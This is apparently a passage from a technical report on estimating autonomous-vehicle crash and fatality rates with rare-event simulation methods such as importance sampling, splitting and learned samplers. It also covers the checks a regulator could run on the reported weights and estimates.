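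Zhao and colleagues reported that testing became about 2,800 times faster for conflicts, 11,700 times for crashes and 18,600 times for injuries. The required precision was modest, an 80% confidence interval of plus or minus 20%. These factors compare miles rather than runs, and much of the gain comes from leaving out uneventful driving. The field study had one closing cut-in every 7.64 miles, and the simulation skipped the driving in between. Importance sampling reduced the number of runs needed for conflicts from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. Any simulation that starts at the cut-in would achieve the rest of the speedup, even without importance sampling.

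In Shanghai, Xu and colleagues found similar savings for conflicts. Plain simulation took 10,391 runs, the method of Zhao and colleagues took 435, and Xu's version, which searches for q with a genetic algorithm, took 286. They also found that plain simulation and Zhao's method gave conflict rates that agreed with each other but differed from the rate in the recordings, because both methods relied on the same imperfectly fitted distributions.

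The 2016 proposal also raises a technical concern, because Zhao and colleagues fitted a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution to the reciprocal of the gap but sampled from an exponential distribution, whose tail is much lighter. The same kind of mismatch gives the narrow proposal in the table its infinite variance. They excluded gaps under 10 centimetres, which keeps the weights finite, but a very short gap could still have an enormous weight and would almost never come up in a few hundred runs.

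### Why weights get out of hand on long drives

A cut-in lasts a few seconds and involves one other car. On a longer drive, the surrounding drivers make a new choice at every time step, and q can change the probability of each. The weight of the whole episode is then a product:

w = Π P(uₖ | sₖ) / q(uₖ | sₖ).

Here sₖ is the traffic situation at step k, and uₖ is what the surrounding drivers do next. Suppose that each second a neighbouring driver makes a risky manoeuvre with probability 1% under P and 5% under q. Each second with such a manoeuvre multiplies the weight by 0.2, and each second without one multiplies it by 1.04. The average weight stays at exactly 1, but the average squared weight grows by 3.4% per second, reaching 7 after one minute and about 430 million after ten.

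By then a typical run has a weight of around 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and the average weight stays at 1 only because of extremely rare runs with very large weights. A crash in the tenth minute is weighted by all 600 factors, even if only the last three seconds contributed to it. Adding vehicles has the same effect as adding time, since ten neighbours produce as many factors in one minute as one neighbour does in ten.

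This problem is well known in other fields that use the same estimator. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gives a two-action example in which the variance of the weight is Aᵀ⁺¹ − 1, where T is the last time step and A is above 1 whenever the two distributions differ. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) gives an example with five samples in which one holds nearly all the weight after six steps. Most worrying for safety work, *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) shows that, under its assumptions, the estimator is unbiased but converges to zero almost surely as the episodes get longer. For a crash probability, that would mean that nearly every experiment underestimates the risk, while a few very high estimates bring the average up to the true value.

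According to *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), this growth in variance has limited most tests based on importance sampling to short segments with few moving objects.

Changing fewer probabilities improves the estimate a great deal. Owen illustrates this by estimating the probability that a software project of ten tasks, each of random length, takes more than 70 days. He first stretched all ten tasks fourfold, and in 10,000 runs, one run held 43% of the total weight. He then stretched only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay directly delays the finish, and used 200,000 runs. The estimated probability was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of about 1%.

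*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to simulated motorway traffic. At each moment, the method changes the behaviour of at most one vehicle, the one most likely to cause a crash, and only if that vehicle poses a threat. All other vehicles follow P, so their factors equal 1. For one of the two vehicles tested, this meant changing 6.5 of the 381 manoeuvres by nearby vehicles per mile, or 1.7%. Each test covered 400 metres, so on average fewer than two of about 95 factors differed from 1.

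To reach an interval of plus or minus 30%, that vehicle needed 87,400 tests instead of 43.9 million, about 500 times fewer. The other vehicle needed 23,200 instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer. It crashed in 4.6% of its tests, but its estimated rate in normal traffic was one crash per 1.54 million miles, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per test. The weights scaled the raw crash count down by a factor of almost 300,000, which gives an authority good reason to check the weights itself.

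### What an authority could recompute

The weighting is done after the simulation ends, so an authority could repeat it on an ordinary computer without access to the simulator or the driving software. The authority would need a log that records, for each run, the random seed, whether the ADS crashed, and the probabilities under P and q of every choice that q affected. Feng and colleagues already record the ratios of these probabilities during the test. Storing the ratios as logarithms is safer, because the product of many small ratios can become too small for a computer to represent. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) computed their likelihoods this way in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*.

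The authority could use such a log to recalculate the estimate and its standard error, and to see how evenly the weight is spread. A common measure of the spread is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², here taken over the runs that crashed. In the X > 5 example, 570 runs produce about 285 crashes and an effective sample size of about 85. In Owen's first attempt at the software project, the effective sample size was 4.9 out of 10,000 runs, and no confidence interval from such a sample can be trusted. A high value is less conclusive than a low one, because it is calculated from the same runs as the estimate and misses any large weight that did not occur in them.

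Another possible check is whether the weights of all runs, with and without a crash, average about 1. The good proposal in the X > 5 example would fail this check because the average depends on values of X near 0, which a normal distribution centred on 5 almost never draws. The check becomes useful if engineers draw a fixed share of runs from P itself, a precaution called a defensive mixture. With a share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10. In the example, this raises the number of runs from 570 to at most 640, which seems a small increase for a test that an authority can apply without knowing anything about the ADS.

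The authority could also replace the base distribution. If it believes the manufacturer's P has too few close cut-ins, it can put its own distribution P′ in the numerator of every weight and recalculate the estimate without new simulations. Suppose that in the X > 5 example the mean hazard in real traffic is 0.2 instead of 0. Multiplying each weight by exp(0.2x − 0.02) raises the estimate from about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.9 × 10⁻⁷, and the same 570 runs still give an error of about 10%. This works only if the log contains the traffic parameters as well as the weights. The new estimate is also unreliable if a situation that q rarely produced is common under P′, because a handful of runs would dominate it. The manufacturer would then have to simulate that situation more often.

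The authority needs the simulator to check whether the crash entries in the log are correct. It could ask the manufacturer to repeat some runs from their seeds while its own staff watch. The obvious runs to start with are the crashes with the largest weights and a random selection of runs logged as safe, since a crash missing from the log lowers the estimate and leaves no weight to inspect.

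## Adaptive sampling methods and their tests on driving software

Adaptive methods use simulation results to find the conditions in which crashes happen. Engineers simulate a batch of episodes and use the ones that came closest to a crash to choose the next batch. The first batches often contain no crashes, so the simulator has to give every episode a danger score, such as its lowest time to collision. These methods can treat the driving software as a black box, so an authority or an outside laboratory could run the search without seeing the manufacturer's code.

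### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method looks for a good proposal distribution q within a family that a few numbers describe, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of episodes from the current q (at first, the base distribution P) and simulate them.
2. Keep the most dangerous ones, say the worst 10%.
3. Weight each of these by its likelihood ratio P(x)/q(x), and refit q to the weighted cases.
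4. Start again with the new q. Once more than 10% of a batch crashes, keep all the crashes, refit q a last time and stop.

The weights keep the search on dangerous cases that are fairly likely in real traffic. Without them, q would drift towards more and more violent cases.

In the X > 5 example, the worst 10% of runs in the first batch have a hazard X above 1.28, with an average of 1.75, so the second batch is drawn from a normal distribution centred on 1.75. The centre then moves to 3.32, 4.80 and finally 5.19. With 1,000 runs per batch, the search takes 4,000 runs, and an estimate with a standard error of 10% takes about 570 more.

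Engineers must be able to calculate P(x) and q(x) for every episode, and the family of proposals they choose must contain a good one. They can easily violate the second condition without noticing. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) tested a version of the method on a simulated pendulum that can fall left or right. The fitted proposal pushed the pendulum only one way and missed the other kind of fall. Over ten trials of 50,000 runs each, the estimated failure probability was on average 54% too low, but the trials differed from one another by only about 5% of the true value. An authority would probably find ten such consistent results convincing.

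### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting does without a proposal distribution. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones:

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(crash | Fₘ).

The events F₁, F₂ and so on are increasingly dangerous, and each includes all the later ones. For example, F₁ might be a time to collision below three seconds, and F₂ below two seconds. Structural engineers, who use the method for buildings at risk from earthquakes, call it subset simulation. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, explains the usual version, which sets the thresholds during the search so that each conditional probability is about 0.1.

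In the X > 5 example, engineers first simulate 1,000 cases from P. The 100 most dangerous have X above about 1.28, which gives the first factor of 0.1. The algorithm then generates 900 new cases from these 100, all of them also above 1.28, and the 100 most dangerous of the resulting 1,000 lie above about 2.33. Repeating this step gives levels of about 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. Of the 1,000 cases above 4.75, about 287 exceed 5, so the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.287 = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, after 6,400 runs.

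Real results would scatter around this value with a standard error of at least 24%. Reducing the standard error to 10% would take at least 36,000 runs, about eight times as many as the cross-entropy method needs here. But unlike the cross-entropy method, this one doesn't require guessing the shape of the dangerous region in advance.

To generate a new case, the algorithm takes a surviving one and changes each parameter a little, usually rejecting changes that would make the parameter much less probable under P. It then simulates the changed case. If the result is less dangerous than the current level, the algorithm discards the changed case and counts the old one again. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples by taking many small random steps. The step size strongly affects how well the method works, because tiny steps produce near-copies and large ones are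 mostly rejected.

Splitting works well for very small probabilities. Zuev used 9,100 runs to estimate a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and got 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰. It can also work with many parameters, as Zuev showed with 1,000, although the danger score in that example was simply their sum.

Driving software is unlikely to be so well behaved. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on the choice of levels. The danger score also affects which crashes the search finds. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which gives sideswipes a lower value than front or rear collisions, and their search found many sideswipes. A score can also give no warning of a failure. Suppose that the software brakes well except when the sun is within a narrow range of angles. Runs just outside that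 range would look safe, so the score would not guide the search towards it.

### Learned samplers

Neural bridge sampling, which Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaces the hard levels of splitting with a gradual penalty on safe episodes. It draws batches from a sequence of distributions

Pₖ(x) ∝ P(x) exp(−βₖ s(x)),

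where s(x) measures how far an episode is from counting as a failure and is zero for failures. The first βₖ is zero, which gives the base distribution. As βₖ grows, safe episodes become rarer and failures come to dominate.

Each increase in βₖ shrinks the total weight of all episodes by some factor. The failure probability is the product of these factors and the share of failures in the last batch. To estimate a factor, the algorithm compares the batches before and after the increase, which works well only if their distributions overlap. The algorithm therefore trains a neural network to transform both distributions into approximately the same normal distribution, and compares the transformed batches.

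The method also requires gradients, which measure how the danger score responds to a small change in each parameter, to direct the search straight towards more dangerous scenarios. Simulators that render camera images rarely provide them. Engineers can instead fit a surrogate, a statistical approximation of the simulator that takes little compute to run, but it may be wrong in the dangerous region that the estimate depends on.

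Sinha and colleagues' test closest to driving was a toy racing game in which 24 parameters describe the track, and they had to use a surrogate for it. They compared two neural networks with almost the same average score (903 and 899). The first had a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ of doing very badly, the second about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶. This is encouraging for ranking driving systems by their rare failures, but the estimates were rough. The typical error was 48% for one network and 35% for the other, compared with about 100% for plain simulation and at least 90% for splitting. In another toy task, driving a car up a hill, splitting did worse than plain simulation because the failures lay in a thin, irregular region.

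Delecki and colleagues instead used a small neural network to set the disturbance at each time step based on the current state of the simulation. This sampler can push the pendulum further in whichever direction it is already leaning, and its estimates were only 4% too low on average. They also tested the sampler on a simple computer-driven car approaching a pedestrian, with a collision probability of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵. The average error was 9%, compared with 28% for the same number of plain runs. Reaching 9% with plain runs would take about ten times as many.

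Each pedestrian episode involved 500 random numbers, five at each of 100 time steps. As on long drives, so many random numbers tend to make the importance weights vary too widely, but a good proposal distribution can limit this. Here the proposal used the same network at every step. The severity of the problem therefore depends on how simple a rule can produce the crashes.

### Which guarantees survive

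The proof that importance sampling is unbiased assumes a fixed sampling distribution q. It still applies after a cross-entropy search if engineers stop adapting q and draw fresh runs for the estimate, as O'Kelly and colleagues did. Delecki and colleagues instead pool all the runs of the search and weight each using the q it was drawn from. The pooled estimate is also unbiased if engineers fix the number of batches beforehand. If they stop as soon as it falls below the acceptance criterion, it will tend to be too low.

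*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) proves that a broad class of adaptive splitting algorithms gives unbiased estimates. A manufacturer relying on this result would have to show that its algorithm belongs to this class. The error formula for neural bridge sampling is a weaker guarantee because it holds only for very large batches and MCMC chains that run long enough to explore the whole distribution.

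None of these proofs guarantees that a search finds every kind of crash. A proposal that almost always pushes the pendulum to one side can satisfy the conditions for unbiasedness and still give about half the true value in nearly every trial. Repeating the search would not help much, as the ten consistent trials showed. A better check would be to use a different method, or to compare the estimate with plain simulation for a milder event that is common enough to count, such as a time to collision below one second.

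### Driving tests before 2025

Three older studies applied these methods to traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) used splitting, then trained a neural network on the failures found to serve as a proposal distribution. *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) applied splitting to a lane change. The results no longer describe current driving software, but they are still useful as evidence about the methods.

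| Study | System tested | Base distribution | Runs | Estimated probability | Gain over plain simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Kelly and colleagues | Research network using lidar, among five other cars on a motorway | Driver models learned from US motorway recordings; assumed starting positions and speeds | 100,000, after 500,000 for the search | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ (time to collision below 0.14 s) | 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events |
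| Norden and colleagues | Comma AI's OpenPilot, among five other cars on a motorway | Similar driver models; varying weather | Seven searches, each starting with 450 cases | About 10⁻⁴ (time to collision below 0.1 s) | Variance 10 times lower with splitting, 100 times lower with the trained network |
| Zaker and colleagues | Two simple vehicle models moving into the same lane | Assumed random disturbances | 100 trials of 100 simulated copies | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ (collision) | Non-zero estimates in three settings where plain simulation gave zero |

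The gain in the first row doesn't count the runs used for the search. O'Kelly and colleagues got a standard error of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ from their 100,000 final runs, but using all 600,000 runs, including the search, for plain simulation would have roughly halved it. Their method did better than plain simulation on a second system, which steered by camera and took about 15 times as long to simulate. They used 20,000 runs for the search and 50,000 for the estimate, and the standard error was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. Plain simulation would have given at least 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ with the same 70,000 runs.

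These gains are far smaller than the factor of thousands in simple cut-ins. One reason is that each episode had about 500 parameters, 404 of which were weights in the neural network that controlled the surrounding drivers. O'Kelly and colleagues limited the search to shifting each weight's average by at most 0.01, to keep the simulated drivers human-like and the likelihood ratios under control. Even with this limit, the search produced traffic that boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster.

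Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system for motorways that requires human supervision. People were already using it, and by 2019 it had driven more than 10 million miles. Each simulated episode lasted at most ten seconds. At about 20 metres per second, a probability of 10⁻⁴ per episode means one dangerous event about every 1,250 miles. The splitting estimate agreed with a reference value from 160,000 plain runs, which is good evidence that the sampling worked.

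The estimated rate of one event per 1,250 miles is much weaker evidence about OpenPilot's safety on the road. It is about 200 times the human crash rate in the insurance institute's study, but it includes near misses, and the simulation had neither a supervising driver nor the radar that most of the real cars used. The search was more informative about causes. In some crashes, low sun blinded the camera, and the software correctly registered uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning module handled this uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the other car. Separate tests of the camera and the planner would probably have missed this problem.

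In the study by Zaker and colleagues, two automated cars on a three-lane road both decide to move into the middle lane. One can notice the other and turn back. Six nested ellipses around each car serve as the levels, and a collision occurs when the innermost ellipses touch. Whenever a simulated pair reaches the next level, the algorithm copies it and continues each copy with new random disturbances. The simulator must therefore be able to save an episode partway through and resume it, which may be difficult for a full ADS with many programs running in parallel.

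Zaker and colleagues varied the distance at which the first car notices the second. At the two shortest distances, splitting and plain simulation agreed to within about 10%. At the other three, plain simulation found no collisions, while splitting gave collision probabilities of 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ and 5.4 × 10⁻⁷. The first of these may be too high. One of the plain estimates is 7.9 × 10⁻⁵, which suggests about a million plain runs. At a probability of 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, a million runs should produce seven or eight collisions, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 2,000. That chance would be higher if there were fewer plain runs.

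### Active sampling at Chalmers

Active sampling uses machine learning to predict the outcomes of simulations that engineers have not yet run. Yang, Imberg and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation*, compared it with importance sampling at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. They tested an emergency braking system on 44 reconstructed rear-end crashes, using 1,005 combinations per crash of how long the driver looked away from the road and how hard the driver braked. They simulated every combination with and without the system, 88,440 runs in total, so they knew the exact answer and could measure each method's error.

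After every batch, the algorithm retrains its prediction model and gives case i a sampling probability proportional to

wᵢ √(p̂ᵢ [(ŷᵢ − μ̂)² + σ²]).

Here wᵢ is the real-world probability of the case, p̂ᵢ the predicted chance of a crash without the braking system, ŷᵢ the predicted benefit of the system, μ̂ the estimated average benefit and σ the typical prediction error. The algorithm therefore favours cases that are common, that are likely to end in a crash without the system, and whose benefit is either predicted to be far from average or hard to predict. As with a poorly chosen q, a poor prediction model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

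Active sampling outperformed importance sampling only when the engineers added no knowledge of their own. Importance sampling did equally well when they sampled each of the 44 crashes separately, or used simple logic to skip simulations whose outcome they could infer. For example, if a driver who looks away for two seconds does not crash, one who looks away for one second and brakes at least as hard will not crash either. With active sampling, such rules reduced the error by 32% to 89% after 6,000 simulations.

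This probably would not carry over to crash rates for an ADS. About 38% of the simulations without the braking system ended in a crash, so crashes were common, and the aim was to measure the system's benefit. The rules also assume that a more demanding situation is always more dangerous. A complex ADS might brake hard for a very close cut-in but misjudge a slightly wider one, in which case the rule would skip the runs that end in a crash.

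### Current driving software

Industry already uses some of these methods. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, discusses a technique that learns a scenario distribution from real traffic and then applies subset simulation. Practitioners said they used similar techniques, and named the large number of scenario parameters as a key limitation. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) addresses this limitation by combining subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling, though for engineering systems in general. Reporting is another weak point, since *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that some studies give failure rates without indicating how statistically valid they are.

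The most relevant recent experiment tested the planning software of Torc Robotics, which develops automated trucks. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car cutting in ahead of the truck, with random errors in the truck's perception of the car's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 plain runs, whereas a simple driver model of the kind tested in many earlier studies crashed in 40% of runs.

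Warner and colleagues then tried two learned search methods, training each on 1,000 episodes. Adaptive stress testing trains an agent to cause collisions using the most probable errors it can. It produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, but the collisions all followed much the same pattern. The other method trains a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, on increasingly dangerous cases. It produced nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied, and the errors involved were far more probable. In four of the nine, the truck could no longer have braked in time. Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planner.

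These percentages do not measure how often the truck would crash, because Warner and colleagues did not weight the collisions by their likelihood ratios. Only the 2,000 plain runs provide information about that rate, and they put it below about 0.15% per cut-in at 95% confidence. To estimate the rate with the diffusion model, engineers would also need to calculate how likely the model was to generate each sequence of errors.

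Splitting would be an alternative, although *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) describes it as inapplicable when each run takes a lot of computation. The plain runs of the truck took about 47 seconds each, so the 36,000 runs in the X > 5 example would take 20 days on one machine, or less than a day on thirty. That seems practical for a type approval. But Warner and colleagues took the size of the position errors from an assumed sensor requirement rather than measuring it, so even a precise estimate would apply only to sensors that meet that requirement.

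## From crashes in a scenario to deaths per hour

An ADS might crash once in ten million cut-ins, but the EU's indicative criterion is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. To compare the two, an authority has to know how often cut-ins happen, how often a crash kills someone, and what other dangers the ADS meets in the same hour. Engineers can estimate an hourly rate by adding up the risks from a list of scenarios. They can also simulate whole trips through traffic that is more dangerous than normal, then correct the crash count as before.

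### Adding up the scenarios

The sum over scenarios is

deaths per hour = Σ λᵢ × pᵢ × dᵢ.

Here λᵢ is the number of times per hour that the ADS encounters scenario i, pᵢ is the probability that an encounter ends in a crash, and dᵢ is the probability that a crash kills someone. A rare-event estimate supplies only pᵢ. The encounter rate has to come from naturalistic driving data, and the death probability from accident research.

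*Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (De Gelder et al., 2021) builds a similar calculation on ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. The standard rates a hazard by exposure (how often the situation comes up), severity (how bad the harm would be) and controllability (how well the people involved can avoid it). Experts usually assign these ratings by judgement. The paper replaces them with numbers, using recorded driving to estimate exposure and simulation to work out what happens next.

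The following example uses invented numbers for an ADS that meets only three scenarios:

| Scenario | Encounters per hour | Crashes per encounter | Deaths per crash | Crashes per hour | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 4 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The car ahead brakes | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.003 | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A pedestrian crosses | 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
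| Total | | | | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ |

The total is just under half the indicative criterion. Pedestrian crossings account for a fifth of the crashes and 87% of the deaths, so halving the crash probability in cut-ins would lower the total by only 3%. The rows also contain the scenario-by-scenario figures an authority needs under Annex III.

The encounter rates are uncertain because they depend partly on how the ADS drives. Recordings of human drivers show how often other cars cut in on humans. An ADS that leaves longer gaps may attract more cut-ins, and Liu and colleagues note that lingering in another car's blind spot also attracts more. If the ADS in the example met eight cut-ins per hour, twice the assumed rate, the total would rise by about 7%. That is tolerable here, but doubling the rate of pedestrian crossings would raise the total to 8.6 × 10⁻⁸.

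### Missing and overlapping scenarios

Suppose the list leaves out oncoming cars that drift across the centre line. The ADS meets one every 100 hours, crashes in one of every 10,000 encounters, and 6% of those crashes are fatal. This adds 6 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour and brings the total to 10.6 × 10⁻⁸, so the ADS fails the criterion even if the three original estimates are exact.

Recorded driving cannot rule out such omissions. If a scenario never appears in T hours of recordings, its rate could still be as high as 3/T per hour by the 3/T rule. If one encounter in a hundred were fatal, engineers would need 3 million hours of recordings without the scenario to put its contribution below 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour.

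Accident records are a better source, since they cover all the driving in a region. Liu and colleagues used them to check the 14 situations in their Behavioral Competency Test, and found that the crash types involved made up 63.3% of reported crashes in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021. Dividing a risk sum over those 14 situations by 0.633 would account for the remaining crashes only if the ADS handled the omitted crash types as well as the included ones, relative to human drivers, and if the omitted crashes were no deadlier. An ADS can also crash in ways that human drivers rarely do, and those crashes would be missing from the accident records too.

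Overlapping scenarios have the opposite effect. A pedestrian may step out just as the car ahead brakes, and two teams working on separate scenarios might each count the resulting crash. If they counted half of the pedestrian crashes in the example twice, the total would rise from 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 6.6 × 10⁻⁸. Overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it, but it could keep a manufacturer from getting approval. A fixed rule, such as assigning each crash to whichever event began first, would prevent double counting.

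Splitting a sequence of events into separate scenarios can also hide a crash. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated collision that began with an aggressive cut-in. The ADS braked to a stop, then pulled away very slowly once the other car had gone, and the car behind ran into it. The ADS would have passed a standard cut-in test as soon as it stopped. In a separate test with a car following behind, it would presumably have started at normal speed and passed again.

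### From crashes to deaths

The probability that a crash is fatal depends mostly on impact speed and on who is hit, so a single average per scenario is a crude summary. In the pedestrian row, suppose 80% of crashes happen at low speed and kill 3% of the pedestrians, while the other 20% happen at high speed and kill 38%. The average is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.1, as in the table, but the high-speed crashes account for 76% of the deaths.

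Researchers estimate these probabilities by fitting injury curves, which relate impact speed to the chance of death, to records of real accidents. If the probability of death in fast crashes could be between 20% and 60%, the average probability is between 0.064 and 0.144, and the total for the ADS is between 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ and 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour.

Engineers can avoid the average by estimating deaths directly. In the importance sampling estimator, they replace the 1 for a crash with D(x), the probability that someone dies in episode x:

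deaths per encounter ≈ (1/n) Σ D(xᵢ) w(xᵢ).

This keeps each crash together with its own impact speed, but it takes more runs because a few fast crashes dominate the sum. In the pedestrian example, if all crashes had equal weights, enough runs to estimate the crash probability with a standard error of 10% would estimate deaths with a standard error of about 17%. The best proposal distribution also changes, because it should now favour deadly crashes over merely common ones.

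Relative errors in a product combine roughly as the root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the encounter rate is based on 50 crossings in 100 hours of recordings, which gives it a standard error of 14%. If the simulation's sampling error is 17% and the injury curve could be off by 40%, the combined error is about 46%. An infinite number of simulation runs would eliminate the sampling error but reduce the combined error only to 42%.

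### Whole trips with one dangerous driver at a time

The alternative is to let the ADS drive through simulated traffic, where the traffic model determines how often cut-ins, braking and merging happen. This approach doesn't require a list of scenarios or a correction for overlaps between them, and a crash can follow from a long chain of events. A group at the University of Michigan has developed the best-known version since 2021. The group calls ordinary simulated traffic a naturalistic driving environment, and the version with extra danger a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment.

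To pick the one vehicle whose behaviour it alters at any moment, the 2021 method by Feng and colleagues looks at everything each neighbour could do in the next second. There are 33 options on a motorway: changing lane to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking. Each option u gets a criticality

V(u) = P(u) × P(crash | u),

where P(u) is how often real drivers do this in the same situation. The method adds up V over all 33 options for each vehicle, giving a total C, and picks the vehicle with the highest total. If every total is zero, all vehicles behave normally.

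The second factor, the chance of a crash, is a guess, because the method treats the ADS as a black box. Feng and colleagues replaced the ADS with simple driver models and used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to work out how often those models would crash when following another car. This took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer.

The chosen vehicle then follows an altered distribution:

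q(u) = ε P(u) + (1 − ε) V(u)/C.

With probability ε the vehicle drives normally, and otherwise it picks an option in proportion to its criticality. The first term is a defensive mixture, and it guarantees that anything real drivers do remains possible in the simulation. Here is an invented example with only three options and ε = 0.5:

| Option | P | Chance of a crash | Criticality V | q | Weight P/q |
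|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0.4945 | 2 |
| Brake hard | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| Cut in | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.0004 | 0.4005 | 0.0025 |

The simulated driver cuts in 400 times as often as a real one, so the cut-in has a weight of 1/400. The computer multiplies this ratio by the ratios from any other altered moments to get the weight of the whole trip.

A bad guess about the chance of a crash only makes the estimate less precise. Feng and colleagues tried ε = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on two simulated vehicles. The best value was 0.5 for one and 0.3 for the other, and even the worst value needed over 200 times fewer tests than plain simulation.

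### From 400 metres to a full commute

Each of those tests covered only 400 metres, and the weights become unmanageable again on longer trips. At the rate Feng and colleagues reported, a 25-kilometre trip would have about 100 moments with an altered vehicle. If the vehicle carries on half the time, as in the example, the chance of getting through 99 of them without an incident is about 1 in 10³⁰.

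Simulations of longer trips therefore need to make dangerous manoeuvres less likely at most moments, and more likely only where they give the most information. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to set that probability. The network takes the positions and speeds of the vehicles as input and outputs a value between 0.1% and 99.9%. Training rewards it for reducing the variance of the crash estimate, so that fewer runs are needed.

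Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at the related task of making the tested vehicle crash as often as possible, because nearly all of the training data came from uneventful driving. Feng and colleagues removed the time steps in which no nearby vehicle posed a threat, which were 99.3% of the total in this task, and joined the rest together. The network then started to learn.

On a simulated three-lane motorway, the trained system needed 1,800 trips of 25 kilometres to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. Plain simulation would have needed 1.7 million. For 400-metre tests, the figures were 44,000 and 100 million. The trained system therefore cut the number of runs about 2,300-fold for the short tests but only 940-fold for the longer trips. Both cases used a simple driver model as the vehicle under test, and a full ADS needs much more computing per kilometre.

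Training can also make the test underestimate the crash rate, as happened when Feng and colleagues trained the network on traffic that it controlled itself. If the network never selects a certain manoeuvre, its training data contain no crashes that result from it. Worse, avoiding crashes that are hard to estimate can improve the network's score. The team solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed 1% probability of a dangerous manoeuvre.

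The result was checked against 234 million plain simulations, and the crash rates agreed. But at a crash probability of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷, those simulations would have contained only about 37 crashes, which is enough to reveal a twofold error but probably not a 20% error. The check is even weaker for individual crash types.

### The Driving Intelligence Test

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published results from testing Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS, with their Driving Intelligence Test. The ADS drove laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights, three roundabouts and a stretch of main road. The ODD was city driving by day, in dry weather, with a speed limit of 30 mph. Each lap began with different traffic and ended when the ADS crashed or returned to the start. The dangerous events came from simulated drivers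 who sometimes failed to notice a neighbouring vehicle, at rates the group had calibrated to Michigan crash data.

The accompanying methods paper by Liu and colleagues gives the formula for the altered behaviour as q(u) = ε V(u)/C, with ε = 3000. This cannot be right as printed, because V(u)/C already adds up to 1 over all options, so the probabilities would add up to 3,000. The term for normal driving is missing, although the text describes a weighted average of normal and critical behaviour. The paper also attributes the value of 3,000 to the 2021 study, in which ε was a probability.

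A May 2025 preprint of the study by Liu and colleagues suggests that the software actually multiplies the predicted probability of each collision by 3,000, up to a cap of 0.1 at junctions and 0.01 elsewhere. A predicted probability of 10⁻⁶ would become 0.003, with a weight of 1/3,000. A probability of 10⁻⁴ at a junction would be capped at 0.1, with a weight of 1/1,000. This scheme would be valid provided the software scales down the probability of normal driving to match and records the right weights. An authority could check this in the group's published code.

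Autoware.Universe had an estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 330 miles. The benchmark for human drivers, from Michigan crash records, was 3.00 × 10⁻⁶, about 1,000 times lower. The Autoware.Universe estimate came from about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of running time on several cloud servers. Liu and colleagues give no confidence interval in their written results.

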